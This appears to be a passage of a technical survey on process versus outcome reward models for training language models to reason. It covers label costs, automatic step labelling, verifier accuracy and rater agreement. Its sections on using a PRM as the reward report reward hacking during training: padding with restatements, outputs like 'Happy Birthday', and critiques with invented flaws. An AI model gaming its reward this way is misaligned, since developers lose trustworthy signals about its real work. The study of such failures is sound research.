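Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI later found that step labels were clearly better than outcome labels for choosing correct answers. They attributed the apparent conflict with DeepMind's result to the scale of supervision. In their view, a small number of step labels works about as well as a large number of outcome labels, and a larger number of step labels works better.

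The amounts of training data fit this explanation. DeepMind trained its ORM on about 680,000 solutions (96 for each of about 7,100 problems) but its PRM on 1,560. OpenAI had about eighty times as many step labels as DeepMind. Because DeepMind had so few, it started the PRM from the trained ORM, which would have made the two behave alike anyway.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) later tested the explanation more directly in *Linking Process to Outcome*. They trained a reward model on a fixed set of solutions, all labeled by outcome, and varied how many of the wrong ones also had their first error labeled. They then used the model to pick one of 128 solutions to each problem in a 500-problem MATH test.

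| Share of wrong solutions with the first error marked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 38.2% |
| 10% | 47.6% |
| 25% | 52.0% |
| 50% | 55.0% |
| 100% | 56.6% |

An ordinary ORM trained on the same solutions scored 49.2%. So a few error locations gave no advantage over outcome labels, while a full set gave a seven-point advantage, as the scale explanation predicts. However, software produced these labels, and the new reward model did much worse than the ORM when it had no error locations. Part of the improvement may therefore come from fixing a weakness in the new model's design.

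OpenAI's step labels could also have done better because its problems were harder. Zhang, Shan and colleagues trained an ordinary PRM and an ORM on the same data, and the PRM led by 5.4 points on MATH but only 1.0 on GSM-Plus, a set of variations on grade-school problems. But with a different base model, it led by 2.0 points on MATH and 2.3 on GSM-Plus, so the evidence for this explanation is mixed.

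At sufficient scale, step labels can improve a model much more than outcome labels. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that OpenAI's gain from using step labels instead of outcome labels was about as large as the gain from using eight times the pretraining compute.

### A theorem about learning from outcomes

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, asked whether outcome feedback needs more data in principle than process feedback. They consider a system that takes $H$ steps. At step $h$ it is in state $s_h$, takes action $a_h$ and earns a reward $r(s_h,a_h)$. Process feedback reveals every step's reward, while outcome feedback reveals only the total. The aim is to use data collected by an old policy (a rule for choosing actions) to estimate how well a new policy $\pi$ would do.

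With outcome feedback, one can look for step rewards that add up to the observed totals, but errors in those rewards can cancel. For example, if the estimate is 0.3 too high for the action at step 2 and 0.3 too low for the action at step 5, it will fit a run that contains both actions but be wrong for a new policy that takes only the action from step 2.

How serious this is depends on coverage, which measures how well the old data represent what the new policy does. Let $d^{\pi}(s_h,a_h)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ reaches state $s_h$ and takes action $a_h$ there. Then

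$$C(\pi) = \max_{h}\,\max_{s_h,a_h}\ \frac{d^{\pi}(s_h,a_h)}{d^{\text{old}}(s_h,a_h)}$$

If the new policy makes a certain move in 20% of runs and the old policy made it in 2%, the ratio for that move is 10. $C$ is the largest such ratio, so a low value means good coverage.

One could compare the probabilities of whole runs instead, but that ratio can be enormous. Suppose that at each of ten steps the new policy always makes a move that the old policy made half the time, and that earlier moves don't affect the state. Then $C$ is 2, but the ratio for the whole run is $2^{10}$, or 1,024. It had seemed that outcome feedback would depend on this second number. Jia and colleagues prove that the first is enough. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

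$$|\hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the new policy's true expected total, $\hat{J}(\pi)$ is the estimate, $n$ is the number of runs in the data, and $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions. The symbol $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant factor. For a given accuracy, the number of runs grows with $C$ and with the cube of $H$. Doubling the number of steps therefore multiplies the required runs by eight if coverage stays the same. This is what it means for outcomes to be statistically no harder to learn from than steps, "up to polynomial factors" in the number of steps.

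The proof relies on different runs passing through the same states. If the estimate is 0.3 too high on the way to some state, it has to be 0.3 too low on all the common ways of continuing from there, or the estimated totals will be wrong. The errors also cancel for a new policy that passes through the same states.

A language model generating text doesn't meet this condition. Its state is usually everything written so far, so two solutions that begin with different words never reach the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that in this case coverage of states and actions essentially reduces to coverage of whole runs. The guarantee still holds, but $C$ can grow exponentially with length. The theorem is more useful for a system like a robot, which can reach the same position by many routes.

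The theorem also assumes that the outcome is the sum of the step rewards. An answer key breaks this assumption when it gives full marks to the flawed fraction solution, so the theorem doesn't cover wrong reasoning that reaches right answers. It also doesn't help when the outcome is missing. It covers only the number of runs, not the computation or the cost of rating each run. Jia and colleagues suggest that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the limits of current algorithms.

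*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to systems that collect their own data. With good coverage, outcome feedback again needs only moderately more runs than step feedback. But the paper also gives two-step problems whose rewards depend on $d$ unknown parameters. In these, the number of runs needed grows roughly as $d^2$ with step feedback and exponentially in $d$ with outcome feedback.

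### When a process reward model is the reward

Standard reinforcement learning methods credit each step with its own reward plus all the rewards that follow, so a model can raise its total by adding steps that score well.

Suppose a PRM gives 0.90 to a sound but difficult step and 0.99 to a harmless restatement of the problem. Compare three responses, with one extra point for a correct final answer in the last column:

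| Response | Sum | Minimum | Minimum plus answer reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution in four difficult steps | 3.60 | 0.90 | 1.90 |
| The same solution with six restatements added | 9.54 | 0.90 | 1.90 |
| Ten restatements and no answer | 9.90 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Summing the step scores gives the highest reward to the response that never attempts the problem. Taking the minimum step score removes the reward for padding, but it still favours avoiding difficult steps. Adding a reward for the final answer fixes that.

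*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind PURE, shows this happening in training. In one example, a response has three steps of preliminary thinking followed by six solution steps. The PRM's scores were about 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99 for the thinking steps, and 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22 and −0.32 for the solution steps. If each step is credited with its own score plus all later scores, the thinking steps get 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82. Every solution step gets a negative total, even the one that scored 0.90, because mistakes follow it. Training on these totals makes the model more likely to write preliminary thinking and less likely to attempt a solution.

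The PRM was trained on PRM800K, a carefully human-labelled dataset, but the problem still occurred. Training with summed rewards collapsed after 25 updates. After 80 updates, the average score on five mathematics tests had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. Adding answer rewards on a tenth of the problems didn't prevent the collapse.

In DeepMind's earlier training with a process reward model (PRM), the model couldn't earn more reward by writing more steps, because the PRM only compared alternatives for the same step. The team also capped solutions at 15 steps.

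### Remedies and how well they work

Cheng and colleagues give every step up to the worst one the worst step's score, and give later steps nothing. In the flawed fraction solution, a PRM that scored "3x + 7" lowest would give that low score to lines 1 and 2 only. With this rule, training stayed stable for more than 200 updates and matched the accuracy of training on right answers in about 30% as many updates. They report an average of 49.3% across five tests, but the five scores they list average 48.3%, the same as training on right answers alone.

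The remedy stopped working after about 270 updates, when the model began to score well by writing "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The PRM scores each step from the text up to that point, so a step's score can't depend on whether a solution follows. Cheng and colleagues saw this kind of reward hacking in every run that relied on the PRM alone.

Mixing in answer rewards for a tenth of the problems prevented this in the main experiment and raised the average to 53.3%. Most of the gain came from one small test, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. The mixture also scored higher on average than either reward alone with two other base models, but by smaller margins. But models can hack answer rewards too. In a run with doubled process rewards, the model began to write long, repetitive solutions that happened to pass the answer check, and training collapsed within five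 updates.

Li, Wang and colleagues point out in *Step-GRPO* that taking the minimum can also give too much weight to a detour, such as an approach that a model tries and abandons before solving the problem. They instead use a weighted combination of the step scores, alongside rewards for the answer and the format. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way improved from 28.7% to 36.7% on AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition, and its solutions there became about a quarter as long. The reward also includes a mild penalty for more steps, so grading the steps may not be what shortened the solutions.

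Developers can also choose whether to reward a step for the chance of success after it or for how much it changes that chance. If a model idles for ten steps with a steady 80% chance of success, the first method gives it a total of 8 points and the second gives it 0. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding the change leaves the best policy the same, whereas rewarding the chance itself can lead to a policy that falls short by at least a third of the maximum total reward.

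Zhang, Shan and colleagues apply a similar idea. Their reward model estimates $h_t$, the probability that step $t$ is the first to put the right answer out of reach. The reward for the step is $\log(1-h_t)$, so the rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log(1-h_t) = \log\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-h_t)$$

which is the logarithm of the estimated probability of a correct answer. No step can earn more than zero, so padding never helps. On its own, this could encourage a model to write as little as possible. Zhang, Shan and colleagues therefore also train the estimate on final answers, so that a response that doesn't solve the problem should score badly.

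One study compared several rewards for training a 7-billion-parameter model. With an ordinary process reward model (PRM), the reward rose quickly while accuracy fell and the text became repetitive. Average accuracy across six mathematics tests was 36.9% with the ordinary PRM, 42.2% with the minimum rule, 43.7% when only right answers were rewarded, and 48.5% with the new reward. Combining the new reward with a reward for right answers raised the average to 49.7%. The new method needs no answer key during reinforcement learning, but its reward model had already been trained on outcome labels.

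Another option is to keep updating the PRM as the model changes, so that new ways of exploiting it stop working. Li and colleagues note that this takes a lot of resources, partly because estimating step labels automatically can require over twenty times as many sampled solutions as checking final answers. PRIME, which updates its reward model from answer checks during training, averaged 44.5% in Zhang, Shan and colleagues' tests, barely above the score from rewarding only right answers. Developers can also skip the trained PRM and estimate step rewards from sampled continuations. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) describes such estimates as less open to hacking than learned PRMs.

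### Why DeepSeek dropped process reward models

The best-known case against PRMs comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the company used no learned outcome or process reward models for reasoning tasks because they were prone to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining them would also have taken a lot of computation and complicated the work. DeepSeek instead rewarded correct answers, which a program checked, and correct formatting. Training with these rewards raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Zero on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9%.

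DeepSeek had tried PRMs early in the project. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how the project developed, lists two further reasons for abandoning them: steps are hard to define in general reasoning, and it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.

These two objections apply to any kind of step grading, and better reward formulas don't resolve them. The hacking objection also applies to learned outcome rewards. DeepSeek used preference-based reward models for general tasks, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 updates, because longer use could lead to hacking.

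Later work shows that developers can delay reward hacking considerably and that adding a PRM to answer rewards can help, but it doesn't show that PRMs would have worked for DeepSeek. Cheng and colleagues trained models of up to 7 billion parameters for at most 1,000 updates, whereas DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a far larger model, for 10,400.

Rewarding only answers also left DeepSeek-R1-Zero with reasoning that was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To fix this, DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1 with two simple forms of process feedback: thousands of examples of readable reasoning and a reward for keeping to one language. The language reward slightly reduced performance.

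Some newer methods add step scores to outcome-based training. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) does this for agents. It takes the scores from a general-purpose model not specifically trained to score steps, partly because trained process reward models tend to do worse than prompted language models on unfamiliar kinds of problems.

### Which feedback to use

| Task | Reasonable starting point | Why |
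|---|---|---|
| Maths or code with a reliable check, where only the result matters | Answer rewards | Cheap, and proven in long training runs |
| Tutoring, proofs or answers with sources | Answer checks plus worked solutions or step labels | Right answers can hide reasoning that misleads the reader |
| Problems of which only some have answer keys | Step rewards, with answer rewards where possible | A few answer checks can limit hacking of the PRM |
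| Decisions whose results take years | Step labels from people who can judge the reasoning | There is no outcome to learn from yet |
| Assistants judged by user satisfaction | Ratings of each action on its merits | Manipulation can improve the outcome measure |
| Designs that are easy to measure but hard to judge, such as chip layouts | Outcome rewards | Few people can tell which design decisions are good |

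## What step labels cost and how to need fewer of them

Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, call the cost of careful human step labels "prohibitive" and say it pushed researchers towards automatic labels. Published figures for hours and pay allow a rough estimate of that cost.

### What goes into the price

Suppose a rater spends $m$ minutes on each step and earns $w$ dollars an hour. On average $k$ people read each solution, and the team discards a share $d$ of the solutions. One usable label then costs

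$$c = \frac{m}{60} \cdot w \cdot \frac{k}{1-d}$$

and a solution with $s$ steps costs $s \times c$.

The last fraction is easy to overlook. *ProcessBench* used three to five experts per solution and discarded about 30% of solutions. The published agreement figures imply that kept solutions took about 3.5 readings on average and discarded ones took five, which makes $k$ about 3.9. Counting the readings of discarded solutions, each usable solution took about 5.6 readings.

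Discarding unreliable raters' work also raises the price of usable labels. In a language task about whether "they" refers to one person or several, *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) reports that crowdworkers nominally cost $40.98 per 100 examples. The researchers had to pay all the workers but used only some of their answers, so 100 usable examples cost $93.33. Carefully recruited local students were cheaper at $68.75, despite their higher nominal price.

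The formula leaves out the cost of training raters. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) reports that this training was the largest single expense in its video-captioning project. New annotators typically needed one and a half to three months of paid training to reach 90% accuracy on test questions.

### An easy case and a hard case

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) report the time and pay for a fairly easy labelling job in *VisualPRM*. They built a test set, VisualProcessBench, from model-written solutions to problems with images, mostly in mathematics. Thirteen people with at least a university degree worked for three days at about $37 a day each. These labellers saw the correct answer, could skip questions they didn't understand, and marked every step as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers reviewed about 10% of each batch and sent back batches that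 contained errors.

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had experts check solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for 80 difficult problems from recent olympiads. Most of the problems asked for proofs or other open-ended answers. Of the 52 annotators, 35 had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. The work took over 500 hours, including a pilot and three rounds of review. A solution took an average of 90 minutes to grade and 63 minutes to review, and the longest took up to four hours.

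Pandit and colleagues don't report the pay, so the table uses $15 an hour, the rate paid to doctoral students in *SafeTutors* (2026), a study of AI tutors. The table also assumes eight-hour workdays for VisualProcessBench.

| | VisualProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions | 2,866 | 200 |
| Step labels | 26,950 | 1,860 |
| Steps per solution | 9.4 | 9.3 |
| Working time per step | 42 seconds | 16 minutes |
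| Working time per solution | 6.5 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| Hourly pay | $4.60 | $15 (assumed) |
| Cost per step | 5 cents | $4 |
| Cost per solution | 50 cents | $38 |

The solutions have almost the same number of steps, but a step in the hard case takes 23 times as long to check. Hard2Verify's raters had to check that every theorem a proof used applied, and that claims made with phrases like "by a similar argument" were justified. At the lower price, a dataset the size of PRM800K would cost about $43,000. At the higher price, it would cost $3.2 million and take 215,000 hours, more than a century of full-time work for one person.

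Even the second price may be too low. At $60 an hour, a hard step would cost $16. If Pandit and colleagues had used *ProcessBench*'s rules for repeat readings and discards, each usable solution would have taken about eight and a half hours.

### Estimating a step from its continuations

The most common substitute for human step labels asks how often a model can still reach the right answer after a given step. The best-known version is Math-Shepherd. It works as follows:

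1. Take a model-written solution and cut it off after step $i$.
2. Have a model write several continuations from there to a final answer.
3. Compare the answers with an answer key.
4. Record the share that are right, $v_i$ = correct continuations ÷ sampled continuations.
5. Repeat for every step.

Developers can train a PRM to predict $v_i$ itself, which is called a soft label. They can also turn $v_i$ into a hard label, usually by counting a step as correct if at least one continuation succeeds.

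Labelling steps by sampling continuations takes no rater time but a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues labelled 2 million steps with 16 continuations each, or 32 million in total. Their average solution had 5.6 steps and 127 words. If the continuations were about as long as the text they replaced, labelling an average solution meant generating nearly 5,000 words.

Later methods need fewer continuations, or none. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses a form of binary search to find the first error. The simplest version tests a step in the middle of the solution, then searches the second half if continuations from that step still succeed, and the first half if they don't. For a 16-step solution, this takes about four tests instead of 16. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual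 Information* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026) uses no continuations. It uses the model's own probabilities to measure how strongly a step points the model towards the right answer compared with plausible wrong ones. Building a dataset this way took 84% less time and 98% fewer generated tokens than sampling continuations.

### Why continuations measure promise

A continuation score estimates the chance of eventual success from a given step, which can be high even if the step is wrong or low even if it is right.

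A developer might sample eight continuations from the step "3x + 7" in the flawed fraction solution. Six carry the mistake through and answer −14, one corrects it, and one drops the minus sign, so two of the eight reach the right answer, 14. The step gets a soft label of 0.25, but the usual hard label marks it as correct.

On a difficult problem the opposite can happen. Suppose a step is sound, but the model has only a 10% chance of solving the problem from there. There is a 43% chance ($0.9^8$) that all eight continuations fail and the step counts as wrong. If the model has a 5% chance of reaching the right answer from a wrong step, there is a 34% chance ($1 - 0.95^8$) that at least one continuation succeeds and the step counts as correct.

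Sampling more continuations doesn't solve this. With 16 continuations, the chance of rejecting the sound step falls to 19%, but the chance of accepting the wrong one rises to 56%. Developers could require more than one success, but that would reject more sound steps. As Zhang and colleagues raised the threshold from one success in eight to seven in eight, their PRMs got worse.

The labels also depend on the model that writes the continuations. *ProcessBench* points out that a score based on one model's chances of reaching the right answer may not show whether another model's step is correct. Lee and colleagues' method doesn't sample continuations, but it still scores a step by its relation to the answer, so a misleading step that happens to point to the right answer could score well.

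### Asking a language model to judge

A developer can instead give a language model the problem and the solution and ask it to check each step. This assesses correctness directly and doesn't need an answer key, but the checking model may miss the same kinds of errors as the model that wrote the solution.

Zhang and colleagues compared 7-billion-parameter PRMs trained on labels from continuations, from a judge (the 72-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct) and from people. The *ProcessBench* score measures how well a PRM finds the first error. The last column shows how often the PRM picks a correct answer from eight solutions.

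| Source of the labels | Labelled solutions | *ProcessBench* score | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd continuations | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| The team's own continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The model trained on human labels was the best at finding errors and needed the least data, although all of those labels came from MATH problems. The comparison between the judge and the team's own continuations is the best controlled, because both were used to label the same solutions. The human labels, from PRM800K, cover different solutions written by a different model, which could explain some of their advantage.

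On the grade-school problems in *ProcessBench*, training on the team's continuation labels gave a higher score than training on human labels (74.0 versus 68.2). On the hardest set, human labels gave the higher score (44.3 versus 19.8). There, the PRM trained on the team's continuations accepted only 54% of sound solutions, while the judge-trained PRM accepted 95%. The lower rate would be expected if continuations failed after sound but difficult steps. The Math-Shepherd PRM was instead too lenient, accepting 95% of sound solutions but locating the error in only 4% of flawed ones.

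The best-of-8 ranking is almost the reverse, though the differences are small. Best-of-8 only counts final answers, so a PRM that predicts success does well even if it accepts bad reasoning. Zhang and colleagues found that four public PRMs gave their lowest score to the last step in over 40% of solutions. The last step usually contains the answer, so these PRMs behaved much like outcome reward models.

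The two automatic methods make different mistakes, so the team kept only solutions where both put the first error at the same step, which left about 40% of the data. A PRM trained on this subset found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels, and far better than one trained on all the continuation labels. The team used a larger dataset, filtered the same way, to train its PRM with combined labels, which found errors better than the one trained on PRM800K.

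*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) used *ProcessBench* to test several ways of training PRMs and concluded that step labels remain particularly important for finding errors. A PRM trained on pseudo-labels, a cheap substitute for step labels, scored very low. But the strongest PRM in the comparison, from Zhang and colleagues, was trained on step labels generated by software rather than people.

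### How good and how cheap are judges?

Newer models judge much better than the one Zhang and colleagues used. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) tested how well judges could tell whether whole proofs were correct. Human graders were right 90.4% of the time and GPT-5 89.3%, a difference well within the margin of error. Running GPT-5 over the test set cost $118. An open model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, cost $3.79 and was right 81.8% of the time.

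*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that the best cheap open models match frontier judges on pass/fail grading at 1–10% of the cost. Requiring a unanimous verdict across several judgments made acceptances more trustworthy, but a majority vote accepted more of the good proofs. The top-ranked model changed between samples and benchmarks.

*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) tested three smaller or cheaper judges and found them either too inaccurate or significantly biased towards certain models' proofs. The researchers decided against using language models to judge correctness, because frontier judges would have cost too much at the scale they needed. Training on a biased judge's labels may teach a model to write like the models the judge favours, and the judge's average accuracy wouldn't reveal the bias. A cheap judge therefore needs testing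 on proofs by the models it will grade.

### Using worked solutions

Many datasets already contain worked solutions, and the continuation method uses only their final answers. Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych (2025), in *SPARE*, have a language model compare the two solutions step by step:

1. The model reads the problem, the worked solution and the solution to be graded, along with instructions and a few examples.
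2. For each step, it finds whatever bears on that step. This may be one or more steps of the worked solution, a sentence in the problem, or another step of the solution it is grading.
3. It explains whether the step is right, marks it +1 or −1, and can name the type of error, such as a numerical mistake.

The model does all this in one response. For the fraction problem, it would match "3x + 7" to "3x − 7" in the worked solution and to the words "7 less than" in the question. The instructions allow one step to match several, so a solution isn't marked wrong just because it combines steps. The researchers also designed the comparison to accept valid alternative approaches.

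The method used 2.3 times fewer tokens than labelling by tree search, which is related to the continuation method. On *ProcessBench*, it generalised well with about 16% as many training samples as the PRMs it was compared with. But it improved the choice of answers only slightly. With 256 solutions to each problem in a MATH test, voting alone got 30.5% right, voting combined with an ORM 31.2%, and voting with the new PRM 32.4%.

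### Training a verifier on fewer labels

A conventional, discriminative PRM has to learn to recognize mistakes from labels that only mark steps right or wrong, whereas a generative PRM writes out its checks and can use the language model's existing reasoning skills to do so. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) introduces a generative PRM called ThinkPRM, which needed as few as 8,000 step labels to outperform discriminative PRMs trained on orders of magnitude more.

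According to Rizvi and colleagues, a more capable model wrote the checks that ThinkPRM learned from, and the developers kept only those whose verdicts matched human labels in PRM800K. At the prices estimated earlier, 8,000 labels would cost about $430 for easy steps and $32,000 for hard ones.

*VRPRM* (2025) reports a similar reduction in step labels for problems with images. Its PRM was trained on 5,500 step labels and 40,000 further examples for reinforcement learning, and scored 7 points higher than Wang and colleagues' PRM, which was trained on 400,000 examples. But the two PRMs started from different base models, and the labels in *VRPRM* came from continuations, so the result doesn't show how many human labels a developer would need.

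### Labels from proof checkers

A proof checker is a program that verifies proofs written in a formal language, in which every inference follows explicit rules. Its verdicts are far more reliable than a language model's, but most reasoning isn't written in a formal language.

*Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) has models solve logic and theorem-proving tasks that the programs Z3 and Isabelle can check, then uses those programs to label the steps automatically. A process reward model (PRM) trained on these labels has to transfer what it learned to ordinary text.

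*LeanPRM* (2026) uses the proof checker Lean to label every step of 10,634 proofs written in ordinary mathematical language. Verifiers trained on these labels beat verifiers trained on PRM800K's human labels on four of five benchmarks, with the same training method and budget. The finished verifier checks ordinary proofs without Lean.

Part of the improvement may come from training on proofs, since PRM800K consists of solutions with short final answers. The researchers didn't have a language model label the same proofs, so they couldn't separate the effect of using proofs from the effect of the labeling method. They also note that all the wrong steps came from Claude's mistakes, which may cover only some of the errors a verifier should catch.

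### What happens on harder problems

Pandit and colleagues used their expert labels to test 29 verifiers. One was the larger of Zhang and colleagues' PRMs, which has 72 billion parameters and had scored 78.3 at finding first errors on *ProcessBench*. It scored 37.3 on *Hard2Verify*, even though Pandit's team had tuned its threshold for accepting a step on 100 of that benchmark's 200 solutions. Random verdicts that were right half the time on both flawed and sound solutions would have scored 50.

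The weaker verifiers passed almost everything. The table shows how often several of them accepted correct steps and caught incorrect ones.

| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Incorrect steps caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 90% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 10% |

GPT-4.1 would seem better than GPT-5 to a developer who looked only at how well these verifiers handle correct steps. But in training, a verifier like GPT-4.1 would reward nearly every step, including false ones. In one typical case, a verifier accepted a general claim that the solution had proved for only one input.

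Verifiers scored higher when they reasoned longer. The combined score for both kinds of step rose from 61.5 at gpt-oss-120B's lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 quick verdicts made almost no difference for the smaller gpt-oss-20B, and more verdicts won't improve a label if the verifier can't detect the mistake.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better. But the drop from 78.3 to 37.3 shows that a developer can't assume a verifier will work on problems harder than those it was tested on.

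### Training a verifier on expert scores

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) start with expert judgements and gradually replace them. They collected 17,503 competition problems that require proofs and had a model write the proofs. Experts scored a random sample, giving 1 to complete and rigorous proofs, 0.5 to sound proofs with minor errors or gaps, and 0 to fundamentally flawed ones.

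The team then trained a verifier to list a proof's problems and predict its score. At first, the reward depended only on the format and on how close the predicted score $s'$ was to the expert's score $s$. A verifier could therefore get the full reward on a flawed proof by predicting the right score and listing problems that didn't exist. Grading a solution by its final answer has the same weakness.

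To fix it, experts scored the verifier's critiques as well. The team used those scores to train a second model, the meta-verifier, which judges whether the problems in a critique are real and justify the score. Its rating $q$ became part of the verifier's reward:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times (1 - |s' - s|) \times q$$

If an expert gives a proof 0.5 and the verifier also predicts 0.5 but its reason is made up, the second term is 1. If the meta-verifier rates the critique 0, the whole reward is 0. With this reward, the average critique rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before. The same meta-verifier supplied both the ratings and the reward, so the ratings could overstate the improvement.

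As the model that wrote proofs improved, its mistakes became harder to find. The team automated the labelling in three stages:

1. The verifier writes several independent critiques of each new proof.
2. The meta-verifier checks each critique that reports a problem several times, and the critique stands if most of the checks confirm it.
3. If enough of the critiques with the lowest score stand, the proof gets that score. If no critique finds a real problem, the proof gets 1. Otherwise the team discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

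The automatic labelling works because it is easier to confirm a reported problem than to find one. It replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and the team found that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements. Experts gave the finished system's proofs full marks on five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

Shao and colleagues don't state how many proofs and critiques the experts scored, so we can't estimate what the human work cost. *ScalePRM* (2025) aims to produce step labels without human annotation or known answers, by using more computation to repeat checks and critique them. But without outside labels, nobody would know whether the checks shared a mistake.

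### Where human labels are still worth buying

A developer should buy a test set first. A few hundred expertly labelled solutions, drawn from the models and problems that the verifier will be used on, can reveal a failure like the one on *Hard2Verify*. At the prices above, 200 hard solutions cost about $7,500, which is little compared with the cost of training a model on bad rewards. The test set is also the worst place to save money by letting a model propose the labels, because people may accept mistakes that the model can't detect.

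For training, the best use of experts is probably to label a few thousand steps or critiques to train a generative verifier, and then to label the cases where automatic methods disagree. Consensus filtering discards those cases, though a verifier could probably learn the most from them. Such cases will take longer to label than ordinary steps, and so will convincing mistakes like those OpenAI selected to reduce the number of labelled solutions needed by an estimated factor of 2.6.

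Bulk human labels are hard to justify for mathematics with known answers, because filtered automatic labels have already produced better PRMs than the human labels in PRM800K. The case for human labels is stronger in fields such as policy advice or medical judgement, where many questions have no answer key for checking continuations, no worked solution to compare steps against and no formal rules for a proof checker to apply. The remaining automatic option is to use language models as judges, and only people who know the field can establish whether their verdicts are sound.

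## Whether people can judge a model's reasoning steps

Researchers can ask a rater whether a step is correct or whether it affected the model's answer. In the fraction problem, anyone who rereads the question can see that "3x + 7" is wrong, but nobody can tell from reading the solution what the model would have written without that line. Step labels record only whether a step is correct, but whether they improve how a model reasons also depends on whether the step affected its answer.

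### Agreement about correctness

Reasoning steps rarely come with an answer key, so researchers usually estimate how reliable labels are from how often raters agree. Raw percentages can mislead. If two raters each marked 90% of steps as correct without reading them, they would still agree on 82% of steps ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Two raters with those habits who agreed on 90% of steps would have a kappa of only 0.44. Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction for any number of raters. On both scales, 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

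Published figures vary a lot. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) had three people label steps in solutions to logic puzzles. *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (2025) compared three annotators on ten solutions by a small model. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2024) asked annotators whether evidence supported each factual step and whether each logical step followed. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) had experts check every sentence of arguments that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote for both the right and the wrong answers to specialist questions. Some questions were about surgery, and others were about the grammar of Lojban, an invented language.

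| Source | What raters judged | Agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PHANTOM RECALL* | Steps in logic puzzles | 89–93% (pairs) | Not reported |
| *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* | Steps in legal reasoning | κ = 0.82 | 0 |
| *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* | Support from evidence | α = 0.49 | 0 |
| *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* | Logical validity | α = 0.46 | 0 |
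| Recchia and colleagues | Sentences about surgery | 80% (pairs) | About 54% |
| Recchia and colleagues | Sentences about Lojban | 84% (pairs) | About 54% |
| *The Open Proof Corpus* | Whole proofs | 90% (pairs) | About 51% |

The chance figures for the last three rows are estimates based on the overall share of flawed sentences or proofs. With these estimates, kappa is about 0.56 for surgery, 0.65 for Lojban and 0.80 for proofs.

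High agreement between raters can come from their instructions. *PHANTOM RECALL* told its raters to mark an error whenever they were unsure. This rule settles doubtful cases the same way for everyone, but it may also lead raters to mark correct steps as errors.

Judges can also agree because they missed the same mistake. *The Open Proof Corpus* estimates each judge's error rate $p$ by solving $0.904 = (1-p)^2 + p^2$, which gives about 5%. This assumes that judges make mistakes independently. But most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, and an error that one judge overlooks is probably easy for another to overlook too, so the true rate is likely higher.

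### Harder problems and more expert raters

*ProcessBench* offers the clearest evidence on difficulty, because mathematicians with doctoral-level training followed the same procedure on four sets of problems. The table shows how often the first three experts all agreed on which step was the first wrong one, or that there was no mistake.

| Problems | Flawed solutions | Sound solutions |
|---|---|---|
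| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH (competitions) | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiads) | 47.8% | 80.1% |

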